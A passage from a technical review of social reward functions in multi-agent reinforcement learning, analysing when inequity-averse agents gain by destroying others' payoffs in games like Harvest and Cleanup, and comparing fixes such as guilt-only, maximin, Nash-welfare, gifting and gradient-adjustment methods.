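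Chen and colleagues expect that a developer could train a model to recognize famous games and play them fairly. They recommend reserving new combinations of payoffs and descriptions for the test, and checking whether the model's choices respond to payoffs at all. For leveling down, the test should include cases in which the model would raise its own payoff by reducing the richer player's. A model that never reduces the other player's payoff even in these cases is following a rule against harm, and the test can't measure its α.

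## Changing the reward or the environment so that destruction does not pay

A designer can check a social reward for an incentive to level down before training anything. Hold every other payoff fixed, lower one other agent's payoff, and see whether the reward ever rises. A reward $U_i$ that depends on the payoffs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ passes if

$$\frac{\partial U_i}{\partial x_j} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } j \neq i \text{ and for all payoffs}$$

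A reward that passes the test never increases just because another agent loses payoff. The agent may still cause losses to gain something else, such as more apples later.

### Applying the check

In each row of the table, the agent's payoff x is 4 and the other agent's payoff y falls from 10 to 4. The weights are α = 1 and β = 0.5.

| Reward | Formula for two agents | Value at y = 10 | Value at y = 4 | Can the other's loss raise it? |
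|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | $x-\alpha\max(y-x,0)-\beta\max(x-y,0)$ | −2 | 4 | Yes, while the other is ahead |
| Guilt only | $x-\beta\max(x-y,0)$ | 4 | 4 | No |
| Sum of payoffs | $x+y$ | 14 | 8 | No |
| Payoff of the worst-off (maximin) | $\min(x,y)$ | 4 | 4 | No |
| Product of payoffs (Nash welfare) | $xy$ | 40 | 16 | Only if some payoffs are negative |
| Equality ratio | $1-\frac{\lvert x-y\rvert}{x+y}$ | 0.57 | 1 | Yes, while the other is ahead |

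Wei and colleagues use the equality ratio to describe outcomes, but it would make a bad reward. Suppose a Prisoner's Dilemma gives each player 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The ratio is 1 when both players make the same choice and 0 when only one defects. An exploited cooperator can therefore raise the ratio from 0 to 1 by defecting too.

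Guilt-only and maximin rewards do not encourage destruction, but neither changes when the richer agent's payoff falls from 10 to 4. An agent with either reward has no reason to cause that loss or to avoid causing it by accident. The sum and the product of the agents' payoffs both fall, so using either as the reward also discourages waste.

The product works only when payoffs are positive, so it is unreliable in games with a 50-point fine. If the agent's payoff is −1, the product rises from −10 to 10 as the other's payoff falls from 10 to −10. Mohamed and colleagues avoid this in their measure of Nash welfare by counting negative returns as zero. That is reasonable for a measure, but a group trained on it would lose no reward by continuing to fine an agent whose return is already below zero.

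The check has to include any scaling of payoffs. If the designer scales payoffs to each agent's past range, as Demir and colleagues do, a large fine lowers the bottom of the victim's range, which raises the scaled value of its later payoffs. Even a guilt-only agent could then reduce its future guilt by fining an agent that is behind.

### Dropping the envy term

Setting α to 0 removes the direct incentive to level down, regardless of how much reward an agent must give up to destroy another's payoff. This loses little in Cleanup because the guilt term produced the cooperation there.

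The main drawback is that free riders can exploit guilt-only agents. With β = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, an apple is worth only 0.27 to an agent that is ahead of its four companions, so it has a reason to clean instead. An apple is worth 0.46 if one selfish companion moves ahead, and 1 if all four do, in which case the agent behaves like a selfish one. Guilt therefore weakens as more free riders pull ahead, which may be why Hughes and colleagues needed a mostly guilt-averse group to get cooperation.

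Dropping envy also removes the policing that preserved the apples in Harvest. A guilt-only agent can still learn to fine over-harvesters to preserve later apples, but it needs a larger expected gain than a selfish agent does. Under the same settings, hitting an agent whose rewards equal its own lowers its reward by 1 for firing and by about 9 in accumulated guilt, so it would have to expect about ten extra apples to break even.

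Agents can also learn restraint without policing. Mohamed and colleagues trained seven agents in Harvest with a purely benevolent preference, which credits an agent when others do well without comparing their payoffs to its own. They added this preference to the policy update rather than the reward. The group earned twice as much as selfish agents and ate its apples four times later on average.

In bargaining, an agent with α = 0 also loses its credible refusal and accepts any positive offer.

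### Lowering the envy weight

A designer who wants to keep some envy in the reward can look for a weight α too small to justify using the beam. The table gives the largest safe α for a group of five with a beam penalty of 0.02 per unit, β = 0.05 and γ = 0.99. It assumes the target is far enough ahead that all the damage reduces its lead.

| Comparison of payoffs | Agent in second place | Agent in last place |
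|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 0.079 | 0.087 |
| Smoothed, λ = 0.9 | 0.0066 | 0.010 |
| Smoothed, λ = 0.95 | 0.0026 | 0.0060 |
| Smoothed, λ = 0.99 | None | 0.0026 |

An envy weight α below about 0.08 is safe in a one-shot game. Smoothing makes this limit much lower because the penalties accumulate. At λ = 0.99, no envy weight is small enough for an agent in second place, because its accumulated guilt toward the three agents behind it is so strong that it would give up reward even if no other agent gained.

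These limits are stricter than needed to prevent the first shot in Harvest. At λ = 0.95, smoothed leads can't exceed about 17 before anyone fires, so a 50-point fine puts the target far behind the shooter, and the guilt term penalizes the shooter for that lead. With β = 0.05, no agent has an immediate reason to fire first as long as α is below about 0.1. Without the guilt term, α would have to be below about 0.016.

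Retaliation is harder to prevent. An agent that has just been hit is about 50 behind the other four, so the limit for an agent in last place applies, and α has to be below 0.006. At that weight, envy makes an apple worth only 9 percent more to the last-placed agent, which is so small an effect that the designer might as well remove the term.

### Raising the price of destruction

If α stays at 5, an agent must lose much more reward for firing the beam before destruction stops being worthwhile. In the one-shot case, an agent in second place must lose more than about 0.57 per unit destroyed, or 28 for each fine of 50, compared with 1 per fine in the original games. This assumes that the three agents behind it are too far back to overtake it when it takes the loss. For an agent in last place, the threshold is about 0.21 per unit. With smoothed rewards and λ = 0.95, the second-place threshold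 rises to 0.98 per unit, or about 49 per fine.

Raising the shooter's penalty also makes each shot more wasteful. At 28 per shot, each hit lowers collective return by 78 instead of 51, and untrained agents fire at random. The designer can achieve the same ratio of shooter's loss to target's loss without this waste by reducing the damage instead. If a shot still takes 1 from the shooter, a fine on the target below about 1.77 is small enough to remove the incentive to fire in the one-shot case, or below about 1.02 with smoothing.

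Neither change can preserve the policing in Harvest, because agents police for the same reason they level down. An envy-averse agent fines a neighbor to reduce its own penalty for having less. If fining loses the agent enough reward to remove that incentive, the agent polices only if it expects more apples later.

A moderate penalty for firing is a compromise. In the one-shot example with three bystanders level with the shooter, if the shooter loses 1 per fine, firing becomes worthwhile when the target leads by about 4. If it loses 5, the target must lead by about 19. The agent would then fine only those far ahead of it, who may not be the ones stripping the patches. There seem to be no published tests of larger penalties with inequity-averse agents.

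### Crediting only the agent's own gains

The envy term rewards an agent for closing the gap with better-off agents, even if it does so by destroying their payoffs. A natural fix is to reward only the part of the gap that the agent closes by earning more itself.

The obvious version adds a bonus of α to each unit an agent earns while it is behind. This passes the check, but an agent can gain by waiting for others to eat first, because with α = 5 an apple is worth 6 to an agent that is behind and 1 to an agent that isn't.

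A better version replaces both penalties with a bonus for the payoff that each pair of agents has in common:

$$U_i = x_i + \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\min(x_i, x_j)$$

With α = 1, an agent with a payoff of 4 facing another with 10 has a utility of 8. If it earns 6 more, its utility rises to 20, a gain of 12, the same as under the original formula. If it destroys 6 of the other's payoff, its utility stays at 8.

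This turns out to be a guilt-only reward in a different form. Because $\min(x_i,x_j)$ equals $x_i - \max(x_i-x_j,0)$, the formula is the same as

$$U_i = (1+\alpha)\left[x_i - \frac{\alpha/(1+\alpha)}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_i-x_j,0)\right]$$

A bonus weight of 1 is therefore equivalent to β = 0.5, and a weight of 5 to β = 0.83. Once an agent gets no credit for another's loss, only the guilt term of inequity aversion remains, so the reward has the drawbacks of guilt alone, including the lack of policing.

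The new form still has a practical advantage with smoothed rewards. An ordinary guilt penalty can accumulate until an agent in the lead prefers to earn less. If the designer instead adds the bonus to extrinsic reward and uses smoothed rewards inside the minimum, an apple is still worth at least 1 to an agent that is ahead of everyone. Whatever the values of α and λ, that agent is no better off leaving the apple unless doing so lets others earn more. This follows from the algebra, but no published experiments appear to have tested this reward. The Take apples game would be a good first test, because an agent with this reward gains nothing from pressing the button.

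### Using milder sanctions

Some versions of Harvest have a milder beam, which removes its target for 25 steps and takes no points. A target that eats an apple every five steps misses about 5 apples, so it loses about 5 points instead of 50, and each hit does about a tenth of the damage.

The incentive to fire hardly changes. The shooter gives up one step of eating and the target loses 25. If both eat at the same rate, the shooter gives up about 0.04 units of reward for each unit it destroys, only twice as much as with the fining beam. Milder sanctions limit the harm from leveling down, but agents can still gain from it.

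Perolat and colleagues tested this beam with selfish agents, and Demir and colleagues with inequity-averse ones. No one has yet tested these agents with a small fine that keeps the original beam's mechanics.

Even without the beam, an envious agent could strip a patch that others depend on or let the river fill with waste.

### Letting agents pay each other

Gifts let agents close a reward gap without destroying anything. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave ten selfish agents in Harvest a second beam that hands out 1 unit of reward, split equally among the agents it reaches. In one version, the giver loses that unit. In the other two, the unit comes from a separate budget, either 40 units per episode or 1 for every two apples the giver has collected.

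With either budget, the agents overharvested and their returns dropped between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500, as they did without gifts. The group avoided this drop only when gifts came out of the giver's own reward, and it then reached its best returns almost 2,000 episodes earlier.

Lupu and Precup think the main reason was that the payments taught agents to use the other beam, which removes its target for 25 steps. Agents in training sometimes act at random, so they made accidental gifts whenever someone was in range. Removing nearby agents prevented this, and the agents had learned to aim by the time the apples began to run out. Generosity contributed little, since gifts became rare in every version, though they may have encouraged some restraint for a while. When Lupu and Precup disabled both beams in the trained groups, returns collapsed, so payments had not replaced sanctions.

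Payments could work differently with envious agents, because a richer agent can benefit from paying a poorer one not to fire. With two agents, the original fining beam, and one-shot weights of α = 5 and β = 0.05, the poorer agent gains by firing whenever it is more than 0.68 behind. A richer agent with a lead of 20 could prevent this by paying about 9.7, much less than the 50 it would lose if hit. The payment leaves the total unchanged and the two agents nearly equal. But it also rewards the poorer agent for being a threat, so envy weights might grow if agents can learn or choose their own. Lupu and Precup didn't test envious agents.

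### Rewarding agents for others' gains

Another approach is to replace the comparison with a reward that rises when others do well. Mohamed and colleagues added a multiple of the others' average smoothed reward to each agent's own reward. Any loss to another agent lowers this combined reward, so it passes the check strictly.

Five agents with a benevolent reward and access to true rewards earned 1,530 in Cleanup, the highest total in the comparison, but the poorest agent earned nothing. The two poorest agents did 96 percent of the cleaning. Nash welfare, which equals the average return when everyone earns the same, was 70, although the agents averaged about 300 each. Inequity-averse agents that used estimated rewards and forecasts earned 12 percent less in total, but their Nash welfare was 270. A benevolent reward removes the incentive to level down, but it may leave work such as cleaning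 to the same agents in every episode.

Moving the inequity-averse comparison from the reward to the policy update doesn't remove the incentive to destroy other agents' payoffs. In the version Mohamed and colleagues tested, an agent that is behind another gives the other agent's success a negative weight when it updates its policy.

Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a shared objective that can range from the sum to maximin. Their α is unrelated to the envy weight, so it appears here as k:

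$$J = \sum_i \frac{(\nu + V_i)^{1-k}}{1-k}$$

$V_i$ is agent i's expected return, and ν is a positive constant that keeps the bracketed term above zero. At k = 0 the formula is the sum of returns. At k = 1 it becomes a sum of logarithms, which ranks outcomes the same way as Nash welfare. As k grows, it approaches maximin. The formula's value rises with each agent's return, so leveling down never increases it.

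The method requires positive rewards, which rules out the fining beam. Choosing a large ν to try to include fines weakens the preference for fairness. With k = 1 and returns of 4 and 10, a gain to the poorer agent counts 2.5 times as much as a gain to the richer one when ν is close to zero, but only 1.06 times as much when ν = 100.

Xu and colleagues tested k = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in Cleanup and Harvest. Higher values generally made returns more equal without reducing the number of apples eaten, but training became unstable above 1 because the objective then depends heavily on the agents that are learning worst. The objective removes the incentive to destroy when payoffs are positive. The experiments provide no evidence about fines.

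### Conflict-aware gradient adjustment

Kim and Sycara keep the rewards the same and change how agents learn from them. Each agent estimates two gradients, one showing how to change its policy to raise its own return and the other how to raise the group's average return. If the gradients are compatible, the agent follows a weighted mix of them. If they conflict, it takes the gradient for whichever return is lower and removes the part that would reduce the other return. An agent earning less than average therefore looks for ways to raise its own return without changing the average, while one earning more looks for ways to raise the average without changing its own return.

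The rule excludes an update toward pure destruction because it would lower the average return without raising the agent's own. Kim and Sycara prove that neither the updating agent's return nor the average falls if the steps are small enough and the gradients are exact, but the proof does not cover each of the other agents' returns. An agent that is behind could still take a unit from another agent, because the average would stay the same.

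They also prove that all returns become equal if the two gradients keep conflicting, but acknowledge that this may not hold in practice. The table compares the Gini coefficients of the agents' returns (lower is more equal).

| Game | Gradient adjustment | Inequity aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Coins, 2 agents | 0.010 | 0.122 |
| Cleanup, 4 agents | 0.223 | 0.536 |
| Harvest, 4 agents | 0.093 | 0.087 |

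In Cleanup and Harvest, the method also gave the worst-off agent a higher return than any of the six alternatives did, so it didn't achieve equality there by making everyone poor.

Unfair Coins is a harder case. Fifteen of every sixteen coins are green, and when the red agent takes a green coin, it gains 1 and the green agent loses 2. The green agent is then 3 worse off than if it had taken the coin itself. If the agents collect every coin, their payoffs are equal when the green coins taken by the red agent make up about 22 percent of all coins. Each agent then averages 0.28 per coin, compared with an average of 0.5 across the two agents if each took only its own color. This isn't leveling down, because the red agent gains, but equality reduces the total payoff by 44 percent.

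The rule therefore prevents pure destruction in theory, when updates are small and exact. Kim and Sycara don't report whether agents attacked each other in Cleanup or Harvest, so it isn't clear how well this protection works in actual training, where updates are approximate.

### Combining altruism and fairness

Wei and colleagues reward each agent for a combination of its own future return x and its partner's future return y:

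$$U = \big(a\,x^{\rho} + (1-a)\,y^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}$$

The weight a sets how selfish the agent is, and ρ sets how much it prefers equal returns. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum with no concern for equality, and as ρ falls, the utility approaches the lower of the two returns. Wei and colleagues say the formula ignores inequality at ρ = 0, but as written it does so at ρ = 1. With a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, returns of 4 for the agent and 10 for its partner give the agent a utility of 7.7. If the agent destroys 6 of its partner's return, both have 4 and the agent's utility falls to 4.

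Wei and colleagues used these settings in their harder, two-agent version of Cleanup.

| Reward | Total return | Equality ratio | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 310 | 0.77 | 9 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 140 | 0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Average of both agents' rewards | 180 | 0.06 | 0 of 10 |
| Selfish | 120 | 0.34 | 0 of 10 |

The agents in the third row, which maximized the average, also had no incentive to destroy, but one did all the cleaning and the other ate nearly all the apples. The preference for equality made both agents work.

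With a single random seed in Harvest, the combined reward gave a total of 720, compared with 430 for inequity aversion. Fairness mattered less there, as performance barely changed when Wei and colleagues varied ρ from 1 to −1 in groups of five. Stronger altruism did keep the agents from depleting the apples.

Both games included the original fining beam, so agents could still destroy each other's payoffs. The reward removes the direct incentive to use the beam, and the agents learned to stop firing it. Wei and colleagues count this as a limitation, since their agents tend not to punish free riders. All agents in a group had the same reward, but a selfish partner could probably exploit an agent that weights the other's return at 0.7.

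A designer should also avoid negative values of ρ in games with fines. Wei and colleagues calculate the positive and negative returns separately. With a negative ρ, both parts are zero when one agent's return is positive and the other's is negative. The reward is then the same whether the poorer agent's return is −1 or −50.

### Calibrating guilt from human data

Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, use a guilt penalty that doesn't compare the agents' payoffs. In their game, two agents take turns choosing either a safe payment or a lottery for both of them, with a separate draw for each agent. If the chooser picks the lottery and its partner gets less than the lottery's expected value, the chooser's reward falls by w times the shortfall.

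The estimate w = 1.118 comes from the happiness ratings of 40 people who had played a similar game. Their happiness fell more after a partner's bad outcome if they had made the choice themselves, and the estimate is based on that difference.

| Guilt weight w | Safe choices | Total return | Gap between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 22.7 | 2.55 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 20.4 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 40% | 20.1 | 1.78 |
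| 1.118 | 46% | 18.4 | 1.55 |

People chose the safe option 48 percent of the time, and the estimated weight came closest to that rate. It also gave the lowest total return, 19 percent below that of selfish agents.

The match is weak evidence that the weight is right. The estimate has a standard error of 7.39, more than six times its size, and a p-value of 0.44, so the data are compatible with no guilt or with several times the estimated amount. For this reason, Mehta and Shah treat the number as a starting point. They also trained each setting with only one random seed.

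The game has no destructive action, so the experiment can't test whether this reward prevents leveling down. With the lottery fixed, the reward passes the check, because a lower payoff for the partner never reduces the shortfall. It could fail in a game where the chooser can change its partner's expected payoff. Suppose the partner's lottery pays 30 or 0 with equal chances, so the expected value is 15 and the average penalty is 8.4. If the chooser first cuts the prize to 20, the expected value falls to 10 and the average penalty to 5.6. The cut leaves the partner worse off and raises the chooser's reward, even though the formula has no envy term.
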